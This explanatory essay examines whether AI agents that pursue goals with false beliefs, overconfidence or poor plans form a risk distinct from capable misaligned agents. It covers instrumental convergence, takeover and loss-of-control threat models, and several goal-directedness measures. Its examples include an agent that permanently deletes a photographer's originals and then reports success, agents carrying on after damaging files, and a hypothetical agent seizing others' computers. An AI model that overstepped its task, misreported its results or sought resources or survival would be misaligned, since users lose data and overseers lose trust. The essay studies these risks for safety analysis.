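# Incompetent Goal Pursuit: Do Flawed AI Agents Pose a Distinct Risk?

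## What does it mean to pursue a goal incompetently?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, usually by calling software tools. It might search the web, edit files or send messages, with little or no human supervision between steps. Much of the writing on catastrophic risk from such systems assumes that they will be good at what they do, but many agents are not. In flawed goal pursuit, an agent acts towards a goal but goes wrong because it has false beliefs, misjudges its own abilities, plans poorly or is wasteful. People assessing AI risk can treat this as a weaker form of a familiar danger or as a separate danger.

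Suppose a photographer with a nearly full laptop tells an agent to free 50 gigabytes. The agent lists the largest folders and finds one of 60 gigabytes called "Photos backup" next to one called "Photos". It concludes that the backup folder holds copies, deletes it permanently, sees that the disk has 60 gigabytes more room, and reports success. But months earlier the photographer had moved the originals into "Photos backup" and left only small previews in "Photos", so the agent has deleted the originals.

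Real agents do this sort of thing. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 68% of the cases with a known reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. (People post disasters and not uneventful afternoons, so the figure describes bad cases, not agents in general.)

### The parts of an agent

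The photographer's agent has a *goal*, to free the space. It has a *world model*, which is whatever it uses, explicitly or not, to represent its situation and predict what its actions will do. Here the model includes the claim that one folder duplicates another. The agent also has some *estimate of its own ability*, in this case of how well it can tell a copy from an original by the folder's name. It uses these to form a *plan* (find the largest redundant folder, delete it, check the disk), takes an *action* (the delete command), and gets *feedback* (the new figure for free space).

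The feedback was perfectly accurate. It confirmed that the space was free and had no bearing on whether the folder had held copies.

Engineers tend to divide an agent into different parts. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) list perception, memory, reasoning, action, and a monitoring step that compares the predicted outcome with the actual one and replans if they differ. That list follows the flow of data through the software, so it has no separate place for a goal or a self-estimate, both of which an analysis of risk needs. "Belief" is a convenient word for information that is held somewhere in the system and generally guides what the system does, and using it implies nothing about consciousness.

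### How each part fails

An agent's goal can be wrong. For example, the agent might treat the free-space figure as its whole task and delete files that it has correctly identified as originals. This is *misalignment*, the pursuit of ends that the developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines it as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. A misaligned agent can still reason flawlessly about how to achieve its goal.

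In practice, it is often hard to tell a wrong goal from a mistake, because an agent may adopt the wrong goal by misreading the request. *MemGen* (2025), a paper on agent memory, classifies this as "demand misunderstanding" and reserves "false belief" for inaccurate assumptions about the environment, the user's state or the context of the task. Zhong and colleagues put 76 of their reports under "wrong goal", including some in which agents deleted files that users had asked them to archive. It is hard to know from the report alone whether such an agent was trying to empty the disk or was trying to archive the files and got it wrong.

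The original case is one of *false belief*. The agent had a fine goal but was mistaken about the folder, and every later step followed sensibly from that mistake. With better planning, the agent would only have deleted the photographs sooner.

*Overconfidence* is a separate fault, and an agent can be overconfident even when its belief is true. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that things it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If the agent is 99% confident that it can recognise a backup folder by name, but such guesses are right only 80% of the time, then deleting the folder was a bad gamble whether or not it held copies. Agents can also overrate their tools. The error list in *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on office software, includes assuming that a tool can do something it cannot. An agent that wrongly expected to be able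 to undo the deletion would be making this error.

A *bad plan* can follow from correct beliefs. For example, an agent may know which folder holds the originals and intend to move them to an external drive, but delete them before checking that the transfer worked. For this reason, *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) scores plans separately from their execution. If the plans score well but the tasks still fail, the problem is probably in the execution.

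With *waste*, the agent may reach the goal but use more time or money than it needed. It might spend nine hours and $400 of computing time compressing files when a $50 drive would have solved the problem, or keep looking for duplicates long after it has freed the 50 gigabytes. The agent failures listed in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) include two common causes of waste, the "step loop" and the "termination miss".

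That leaves the *lapse*, in which the agent has the right information and acts against it. For example, it notes that the folder holds originals, then deletes the folder anyway. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report something close to this. They had gpt-oss-20b, an openly available language model, move through a small text grid, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three cases they examined, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. Three cases show that this can happen, but not how often.

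Their way of separating a lapse from a shortage of information is perhaps more useful. They split the expected loss from an action into two parts. The *belief-action gap* is the value lost by not taking the best action available given what the agent believes. The remainder is the value of perfect information, or how much the agent would gain by learning the true state before choosing.

The photographer's folder shows how the split works. Suppose deleting copies is worth 1, deleting originals is worth −100, and leaving the folder alone is worth 0. If the agent is 95% sure that the folder holds copies, deletion has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05. Leaving the folder alone is better given the agent's own beliefs and values, so an agent that deletes has a belief-action gap of 4.05. Learning what the folder held before acting would have added another 0.95 in expected value.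 If the agent is 99.9% sure, deletion has an expected value of about 0.9 and the gap is zero. The agent has then chosen the best action given its belief, and if the originals are lost, the loss is due to the mistaken belief.

In the grid, letting the model reason before it moved cut the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268. The model's position became harder to decode from its internal activations after it reasoned, so better knowledge of the grid does not seem to explain the improvement. The numbers are rough because Okcu and colleagues had to infer the model's values from its behaviour, and the inferred values predicted only 45% of its moves after reasoning, with four moves to choose from.

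### Where a language model's beliefs come from

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. On its own, the model only produces text. It becomes an agent when it "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) puts it in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. The model writes a request to use a tool. Surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there until it reaches a stopping condition. The conversation so far serves as short-term memory.

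The photographer's agent gets its information about the laptop only from its model's training, its tools' output, and notes from earlier steps, any of which can mislead it.

Training gives an agent general expectations about the world. Text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, argues that learning to predict text may give a language model an implicit world model. Zhu also warns that people use "world model" for very different things, from video generators to learned simulators. *EvoBelief* (2026) divides a working agent's model into one part that covers what is true of the present situation and another that covers how the environment responds to actions. The photographer's agent was wrong about the situation. It had learned from training to expect a folder called "backup" to hold copies, which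 is usually true but was false on this laptop. If it had expected the delete command to move files to a recycle bin, it would have been wrong about how the environment responds.

An agent's beliefs can also become outdated during a long task, as files move, permissions change and other people keep working. Song and Cai (2026) point out in *Ask the World Before Acting* that an agent's record of its own actions helps it track the changes it caused but may give it little evidence about the rest. More reasoning does not reliably fix this, because the missing fact is in the environment. The agent has to check, and each check uses a step that could have gone to the task. If it checks only what it is unsure about, it will miss the dangerous beliefs, which are the false ones it holds confidently.

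Feedback does not always show an agent what its action did. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the state of a computer but may return no informative output. Agents can also lose instructions. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which a user's instruction dropped out of the conversation when the software condensed a long session.

An agent can also act on beliefs that were never true. False information that a model presents as fact is usually called a *hallucination*. Aghzal and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on live websites and gave it a list of the actions available on each page. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, the model chose one that was not on the list. Most commonly, it invented a control, such as "Search" or "Find", that its strategy required but the page lacked. The model seems to have chosen a plan first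 and then assumed the page would support it. A simple classifier reading the model's activations could often predict the invention before the model had written any of its action (it scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model is weak by late-2026 standards, so the one-in-three rate should not be applied to leading agents.

How good does a world model have to be for an agent to be competent at all? Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result about this. Consider an agent that can complete sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent. From its choices alone, one can work out the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error no larger than

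√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

This error shrinks as the agent can manage longer tasks, so an agent that is competent over long tasks must have learned an accurate model of its environment. But the guarantee is weak for rare outcomes. With *n* = 50 and δ = 0.1, the bound permits an error of about 2.1 percentage points for an outcome that happens 1% of the time, so a fairly competent agent could treat that outcome as impossible. A backup folder full of originals is one such outcome. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and that the environment's rules never change, and neither is true of a laptop.

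### The usual picture, and two answers

Classic arguments about catastrophic AI begin with an agent that has few of these faults. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard version in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general" and argues that more or less any level of it could be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom's thesis of *instrumental convergence* adds that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, including survival, keeping its goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. For example, an agent whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi could use other people's computers to calculate more of them.

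In this picture, the agent is dangerous because it sees that resources and survival would help it reach its goal, and it is good at getting them. Even behaviour that looks wasteful can be skilful by the agent's own standards. Bostrom imagines an agent that has made the 32 paperclips it was built to make and goes on acquiring resources to verify the count, because nothing it values counts against checking again. He allows that an extremely intelligent agent might fall short of full rationality in some domains, but he doesn't discuss such agents at length in this argument.

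The *weaker-agent* answer treats a flawed agent as the same kind of agent with less skill. On this view, incompetence hinders bad goals as much as good ones. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons, other things being equal, so a less intelligent agent may never notice that it has reason to resist shutdown. Even if it did notice, it would still have to succeed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a system would need to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and block countermeasures before humans lost control of it. An agent that cannot tell a backup from an original would probably fail at all of that. The deleted photographs are a real loss, but computing has always had losses of this kind, and there are known remedies, such as backups and restricted permissions. If this view is right, a risk model can account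 for flawed agents by lowering its setting for capability, without adding a new category.

Some definitions also build competence into agency. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda by more than a hundred contributors, defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals and requires an agent to have some ability to plan and adapt, whereas Willison's loop requires neither planning nor adapting. Formal measures of goal-directedness differ in whether they include competence at all.

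The *separate-hazard* answer starts from the photographer's case, where a less skilled agent does more harm. A more competent agent with the same goal and access would have opened a few files and left the folder alone. The agent's power to destroy the photographs came from the user's permission, not its skill, so the delete command worked even though the agent was wrong. Mistaken agents are also hard to predict. Instrumental convergence lets an observer guess what a capable agent will seek without knowing its final goal, but guessing what a mistaken agent will do requires knowing which false belief it is acting on.

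On this view, the harms also don't have to stay small. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control if AI causes enough disruption, even if no AI gains control. If that is right, the list of abilities in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only one route to disaster, the one where an AI has to outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it.

The risk from an incompetent agent therefore depends largely on whether the harm in question requires it to succeed at something. An agent would have to succeed to seize resources against human resistance, but it can destroy a folder by mistake, and it could make the same mistake with access to a hospital's records or a power grid. How much access people will give to agents that still make such mistakes depends on the people as well as the agents.

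## Is a flawed agent less of an agent?

The view that a flawed agent is a weaker agent would be easy to defend if pursuing a goal badly were the same as pursuing it less. Some philosophers, thinking mostly of people, have argued something close to this, that a creature that reasons badly enough has no goals or beliefs at all. If they are right, there is a limit to how incompetent an agent can be.

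### How much rationality does a goal require?

Goals cannot be observed directly, so observers attribute them to make sense of what something does. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) describes how. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*. If it reliably predicts a wide range of what the thing does, then in his view the thing really has beliefs and goals, and there is nothing more to having them. The stance works on people almost all the time, and it also works on chess computers. It is useless for a lectern, because we can already predict that the lectern will stay where it is without supposing that it wants to.

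To predict what an agent will do from its beliefs and wants, an observer has to assume that it tends to do what serves its wants. Without that assumption, "it wants disk space and thinks this folder is redundant" doesn't lead to "it will delete the folder". So the observer "starts with the ideal of perfect rationality and revises downward". The agent can still have false beliefs, but explaining how it came to hold one means citing mostly true beliefs. The photographer's agent believed falsely that the folder held copies because it believed truly that the folder was called "Photos backup" and that folders with such names usually hold copies. If the breakdowns in rationality get bad enough, the observer can no longer use the stance to work out clearly what the agent believes, and Dennett accepts that there is then no fact of the matter about exactly what it believes.

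Donald Davidson made rationality a condition of understanding anyone. Under his *principle of charity*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* quotes, an interpreter must look for a theory that finds a person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". The interpreter has to work out what someone's words mean and what that person believes at the same time, and can only do so by assuming that most of the beliefs are true. If an agent's notes describe backups as small, round and best eaten warm, it is more likely that the agent uses "backup" to mean some kind of biscuit than that it has many false beliefs about backups. On this view a wholly irrational agent is impossible, because something too irrational to interpret would not count as an agent.

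Cherniak (1981) argues in *Minimal Rationality* that an agent doesn't have to be perfectly rational. Perfect rationality would take unlimited memory and computing time, so no real creature has it. For an agent with limited time, a rough shortcut may even be the rational choice. An agent only has to draw some of the conclusions that follow from its beliefs, and take some of the actions that make sense given its beliefs and goals. If it did none of this, knowing its beliefs and goals wouldn't help us predict its behavior.

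Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects that people don't start by assuming perfect rationality when they interpret each other. Suppose a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little in change. An observer who assumed perfect rationality would suspect that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is cheating, but real customers assume that he isn't very good at sums yet. Similarly, if an astronaut miscalculates a control setting by hand and sends the craft into a spin, nobody concludes that the astronaut had no beliefs about the controls.

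Stich's reply still allows that an agent must meet some minimum standard. He agrees that people become reluctant to attribute beliefs to someone who makes enormous numbers of mistakes and ends up with many bizarre opinions. He also describes a single failure that is hard to make sense of. Otto's job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. He remembers the instruction, sees the light and is paying attention, but it never occurs to him to order the evacuation. Most people would look for a hidden motive before believing this. This lapse is harder to reconcile with Otto's being an agent than a false belief would be.

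People who reason badly still act for reasons. Davidson held that explaining an action by its reason is a kind of causal explanation. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* puts the argument, a person may have many reasons for an action and yet act on only one of them. On this account, that reason need not be a good one. The photographer's agent deleted the folder because it believed the folder was a duplicate, and that belief was its reason even though it was false.

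The photographer's agent easily qualifies as an agent by any of these standards. But they are minimum standards, and meeting them doesn't settle whether one agent can be more of an agent than another.

### Agency by degrees

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, argues that it can, and in several ways at once. On his account agency has five dimensions, each of which comes in degrees:

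- *Goal-directedness* is seeking certain states in many situations and in the face of disturbance. Even bacteria have a little of it.
- *Autonomy* is acting without anyone's prompting and, at higher levels, learning from the world.
- *Efficacy* is affecting the world without someone else's help.
- *Planning* is making decisions that depend on one another over a long stretch of time.
- *Intentionality* is acting for reasons, which for Dung involves having beliefs and being able to reflect on them.

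Strictly speaking, A has more agency than B on this account only if A scores at least as high as B on all five dimensions and higher on at least one. Many pairs of systems therefore can't be ranked. For example, a brilliant planner that can only give advice and an incompetent one with permission to delete files each score higher on a different dimension, so neither is more of an agent than the other.

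Accuracy isn't one of the five dimensions. A system with beliefs has to adjust them to new evidence, but they don't have to be right. Competence does affect efficacy, though, because Dung reserves the top grade for systems that act on the physical world "directly and successfully". An agent that deletes the wrong folder affects the disk as much as one that deletes the right folder, but it might miss the top grade because it has failed. *Agency from a causal perspective*, which counts eight dimensions, also includes how effectively a system adapts.

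Dung thinks at least four of the five dimensions matter to whether an AI could take power from humans, but finds the relevance of intentionality unclear. Planning matters because a takeover would probably need a long series of careful steps. But deleting a folder takes one step, so a low score for planning offers little protection against it.

### Goal-directedness as predictability

Researchers have tried to turn the goal-directedness dimension into a number. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's idea that a goal is worth attributing if it helps to predict behaviour. They use a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is. By their definition, a decision is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis "this decision is optimising that function" predicts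 it well. In simplified notation, the score is

MEG = max E[ Σ ( log *m*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*k*) ) ].

Here *d* is the action that the agent actually takes, *s* is what it can observe, and *k* is the number of options it has. The sum runs over all the agent's decisions, and E is the average over how things turn out. The term *m*(*d* | *s*) is the probability that a model of a goal-pursuer would give to that action. MacDermott and colleagues don't want to assume that only perfect agents have goals, so they use a whole family of models, one for each level of success that an agent could have. Each model is as random as its level of success allows. The score comes from whichever model predicts the agent best, and it measures how much better that model does than blind guessing. (MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness"; entropy is a measure of randomness.)

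Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. The best model also gives that choice an 80% chance, so the average log-probability of the mouse's moves is −0.50, which is 0.19 higher than the −0.69 from a coin flip. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

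An agent that makes random slips counts as less goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues checked this in a small simulated world where the agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. As they made the agent choose at random more often, its goal-directedness score fell towards zero.

Consistent mistakes need not lower the score. A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the hypothesis that it cares about cheese predicts its behavior perfectly once the model includes agents that seek the worst outcome. MacDermott and colleagues point this out. They see the score as a measure of how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and they suggest adding a minus sign for anyone who would rather count the mouse as negatively goal-directed.

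This has an awkward result for the photographer's agent. Suppose that 95% of folders called "backup" hold copies, and that the agent sees only the name. With the same values as before, deleting such a folder loses 4.05 on average. An agent that is wrongly certain that every such folder holds copies, and so deletes them all, makes the worse choice every time. It scores 0.69, the same as an agent that always leaves them alone. With the minus sign it scores −0.69, as if it were trying to destroy photographs, because the calculation uses the true odds and leaves out what the agent believes.

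### Allowing for ability

An agent can also do badly because it isn't able to do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, complain that earlier measures, including MEG, mix up goal-directedness with capability. (Given the mouse that runs from the cheese, the complaint fits MEG only loosely.) They define goal-directedness as a propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

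GD = ( E[*R*(π)] − E[*R*(π₀)] ) / ( max E[*R*(π′)] − E[*R*(π₀)] ).

*R* is the score on the task and E again means an average. The *policy* π is the agent's actual way of choosing actions, and π₀ chooses at random. The policies π′ are all those available to an agent with the same relevant capabilities, and "max" means the best of them. The top line is how much the agent gains over random behaviour, and the bottom line is how much it could have gained by making full use of its abilities.

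Suppose random play on a task earns 12 points and a perfect agent would earn 20. Everitt and colleagues' formula divides an agent's gain over random play by the most that agent could gain, and doesn't use the perfect agent's score. Agent A can earn 16 points but gets 15, so its goal-directedness is (15 − 12) / (16 − 12) = 0.75. Agent B can earn only 14 and gets 14, so it scores (14 − 12) / (14 − 12) = 1.0. B is more goal-directed than A even though it earns fewer points. A plain measure of performance might divide by the perfect agent's gain instead, which would give A 0.375 and B 0.25 and reverse the order.

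It is hard to measure what an agent could do if it tried. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that break into pieces, and tested each piece alone. In one task, a language model had to choose two blocks from a set and build the tallest possible tower. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was noisy, with a typical error of about 10% of the block's height. The blocks were all between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, so an agent that measured each block only once would often pick the wrong pair. Averaging four readings would halve the typical error. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size as in that test but always stacked the two blocks it thought were tallest. They used the simulated agent's result in the denominator of the formula.

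In other tasks, the goal was two towers as close in height as possible. In some versions, the model also had to build the towers while the software replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks.

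Most of the models fell short of what they could do, especially when they had to gather information. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. The tests couldn't distinguish the scores of the two most goal-directed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, from a full score.

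Some of the results resemble agents A and B. No model did the building task with interruptions perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly but did no better than the others when it also had to choose the towers, so it scored lower. The ranking of models stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score depends on the model and not only on the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below its ability.

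These results come from early 2025 models that didn't do extended reasoning. Everitt and colleagues also tried some that did, but those often made up the environment's responses, which made systematic testing difficult.

A low score could have several causes. Everitt and colleagues describe it as unwillingness to use a capability, which may be right. But a model that takes only one reading may also have misjudged how much a second would help, which sounds more like poor calibration than slacking. Or it may have been pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measurement.

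The formula distinguishes between two explanations for the deletion, though the photographer would probably not care which is true, since the photographs are gone either way. If the agent would open some files and answer correctly when asked only whether the folder holds copies, then it failed to use an ability it had, and the deletion counts against its goal-directedness. If it couldn't have told copies from originals however hard it tried, it may be fully goal-directed.

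### Looking inside

An agent can make full use of its abilities and still act on a wrong picture of the world. To detect this, a researcher needs to compare the agent's actions with its picture of the world. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using gpt-oss-20b, the same model Okcu and colleagues used to study lapses. The model saw the whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square, on grids ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15.

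Arghal and colleagues first tested the model's behaviour. All its moves were optimal on open grids, but only 66.6% were in dense mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on quirks of the layout. It could also handle an intermediate goal, and always succeeded when it had to fetch a key to open a door. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect it had learned from its training text that keys in games are worth having. If so, its mistake resembles that of the photographer's agent, which had learned that folders called "backup" are safe to delete.

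Arghal and colleagues then trained a *probe*, a small separate network that learns to read information from a model's internal activations. Their probe predicted what was on each square of the grid and was right about 70% of the time. The resulting maps placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average, but were inaccurate about walls.

On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the model's decoded map. This suggests that many of the failures came from the model's faulty picture of the grid rather than from weakness in pursuing the goal.

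The evidence is weaker than that percentage suggests. Usually one or two of the four possible moves are optimal on any map, so some of the matches would be luck. In the densest mazes, where the model did worst, the figure was only 37.4%. Across all moves, the decoded map matched the model's choices slightly less often than the real grid did (82.5% against about 87%), which is surprising if the model was acting on that map. Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they reduced a blurry position to a single square. When they altered the activations one layer at a time at the points where the probe read the map, the model's moves didn't change, so it may have held this information without using it in that form.

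Still, the belief-action gap can test whether an action made sense given what the agent believed, which the other two measures can't. MEG compares the agent's choices with what would be best given the true odds, and Everitt and colleagues compare its results with its abilities. Judged by the belief-action gap, the photographer's agent may have pursued its goal perfectly well.

### Does goal-directedness belong to the agent?

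In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any of these methods measures a property of the agent. They argue that a goal-directedness score only shows how well some formal model fits the system, and that whoever measures it chooses the model.

Part of their case concerns how exactly to state the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, the photographer's agent succeeded completely if its goal was to free 50 gigabytes, but failed badly if the goal was to do so without losing any photographs. The same agent can therefore count as competent or incompetent depending on how its goal is stated.

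They also describe a mouse that looks for cheese in a grid that has none. Nothing it does affects whether it gets cheese, so a determined search is indistinguishable from wandering, and MEG is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that Everitt and colleagues' method may help with such problems, but here the agent, the random policy and the best possible policy all earn the same, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. This matters for flawed agents in particular, because an agent with false beliefs may well search for something that doesn't exist.

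They are not convinced by looking inside a system either, because different systems could pursue the same goal through very different internal workings, and part of what makes something a goal may lie outside the system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a good reason not to expect goals to be found in the same place in every network. It is less of a problem for Arghal and colleagues, who read the activations of a single model while it worked on a grid that they could check.

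Much of this is right, and MacDermott and colleagues concede some of it. They note that nearly any system looks perfectly goal-directed if one takes its own actions as the goal, and that the score depends heavily on which outcomes one considers. But it doesn't follow that there is no fact of the matter. Dennett himself held that an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that its success or failure is "perfectly objective". Dung also holds that the patterns really exist in the behaviour. Once someone has fixed the goal, the options and the comparison, anyone can check the score, just as anyone can check a car's speed after agreeing what it is relative to. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to such measures where the assumptions are explicit and suit the setting.

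The objection does rule out an unqualified claim that one system is less of an agent than another. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on an AI safety forum, recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat a given system as an agent, instead of debating whether AI systems will "be agents". Anyone who claims that a system is less of an agent should be equally careful, and should first say how they are measuring agency.

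### Which measure?

If the measure includes competence, a flawed agent is more or less by definition a lesser agent. Anyone who gives the weaker-agent answer must still show that lesser agents do less harm, which doesn't follow from the definition. MEG also doesn't reliably give flawed agents lower scores. Random slips lower the score, but a firmly held false belief can leave it at the maximum, so it matters a great deal whether an agent's errors vary from run to run or are always in the same direction.

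If the measure leaves competence out, a flawed agent can be as much of an agent as a skilled one. Agent B is fully goal-directed but not very capable. Everitt and colleagues warn that excessive goal-directedness is a prerequisite for an AI to use unsafe means towards a longer-term goal. B's low ability does not lower its goal-directedness score, though it may keep B from carrying out the more demanding plans.

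Risk assessors would therefore do better to measure how hard an agent pursues a goal separately from how competent it is. The first affects whether the agent will keep going when it should stop, and the second affects how often it achieves its goal. With a single agency score, a capable agent that doesn't try very hard would get the same number as a clumsy one that never gives up, even though the clumsy one is more worrying to leave unsupervised with access to a delete command.

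## When is an imperfect way of pursuing a goal still rational?

Competence has to be measured against a standard, and by the standard of a perfect reasoner, every agent and every person is incompetent. The photographer's agent judged a folder by its name without opening any of the files. That looks careless in hindsight, but people throw things away on no better evidence, and an agent that read every file on a disk before touching any of them would rarely finish a job. Economists, computer scientists and psychologists have all tried to say when such a shortcut is a mistake and when it is sensible.

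### Good enough

Classical economics assumed that a chooser knows what each option leads to, can rank all the outcomes, and works out which option is best. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), saw no evidence that people do this, or can, when a choice is at all complex. He proposed a less demanding procedure in which the chooser divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, looks at the options one at a time, and takes the first whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. Simon called the dividing line the *aspiration level* and later named the procedure *satisficing*.

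One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who must accept or refuse each offer before the next one arrives. The ideal minimum price to accept each day is what the seller can expect to get by waiting. Suppose the house must be sold within three days and each day's best offer is equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000 (the prices are from 1955). On the third day the seller must take whatever is offered, which is $15,000 on average, so on the second day only an offer above $15,000 is worth taking. That policy brings in $16,250 on average, so on the first day the seller should hold out for $16,250. But this calculation requires the odds of every offer, which real sellers don't have. Simon's seller instead starts with a high price, watches what people offer, and adjusts the price until someone meets it.

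This can greatly reduce the number of options to examine. Simon tried a similar method on two chess positions. Looking ahead eight moves for each player gave about 10²⁴ legal sequences. By searching only for lines that led to a clearly won position, he cut the number to examine to fewer than 100. The player only has to find a good move and doesn't need to check whether a better one exists.

The photographer's agent also satisficed, because it needed 50 gigabytes and took the first folder that would free that much space. Its mistake was to make space the only requirement. Simon allows an outcome to have several requirements, each with its own minimum, as when someone choosing a job cares about both salary and climate. If the agent had also required near certainty that no originals would be lost, the folder's name wouldn't have been enough evidence, and the agent would have kept searching.

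Simon conceded that such shortcuts may not be even the best approximations creatures are capable of. How well a shortcut works also depends on the creature's environment. In a sequel the following year, Simon asked how simple a creature's way of choosing could be while still producing the well-adapted behaviour observed. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory.

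Suppose an animal wanders at random, eats whatever it bumps into, and can survive 50 steps without food. If it has a 10% chance of finding a meal at each step, its chance of starving before the next one is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If the chance per step is 1%, it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The animal has the same abilities in both places, but wandering is a good strategy where food is common and a terrible one where it is scarce.

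### The best program for the machine

Simon described how limited creatures choose, but he gave designers no general way to tell which design to build. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian wanted a standard that a designer could meet.

The usual standard in economics was *perfect rationality*, which means always taking the action with the highest expected utility given what the agent has perceived. Outside trivial environments, no agent has time for this. AI researchers had settled for *calculative rationality*, in which the agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started thinking. Such a chess program picks the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Having the agent first work out how long to think about each move doesn't help much, since that also takes time and is often harder than choosing the move.

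Russell and Subramanian's solution, *bounded optimality*, is to judge the agent's whole program instead of its separate actions:

*l*\* = argmax V(*l*, *M*, *E*).

Here *M* is the machine, *E* is the set of environments the agent may face, weighted by how likely each one is, and V is how well things turn out on average when program *l* runs on *M* in *E*. "Argmax" means the program that makes V as large as possible, out of all the programs that *M* can run. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of chess programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules. That program is bounded-optimal. (Russell and Subramanian did not offer to name it.)

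A bounded-optimal program may still play a terrible move in some rare position, because any program that handled that position better would do worse overall. Critics who call it irrational would have to show that a better program could have run on the same machine.

Time pressure can also make a cruder method the right one. Russell and Subramanian describe an agent with three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and yield actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline falls at random within ten seconds, and when it arrives, the agent takes the best action it has computed. If it runs only the 7-second procedure, it finishes 30% of the time, for an average value of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure finishes half the time, for an average of 0.25. If the deadline always fell at ten seconds, the slowest procedure would be best.

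They also simulated a mail-sorting machine that must read a postcode before the next letter arrives, using neural networks that were more accurate the longer they ran. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence also coped better when the gaps between letters became more variable, because a quick network had usually produced some answer before time ran out.

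### Charging for thought

*Resource rationality* applies the same idea to human minds. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best strategy for a decision as the one that maximises

E[value of the result] − E[cost of thinking].

The main drawback of thinking is that it takes time and attention the mind could have used for something else. Only the strategies people can carry out are compared.

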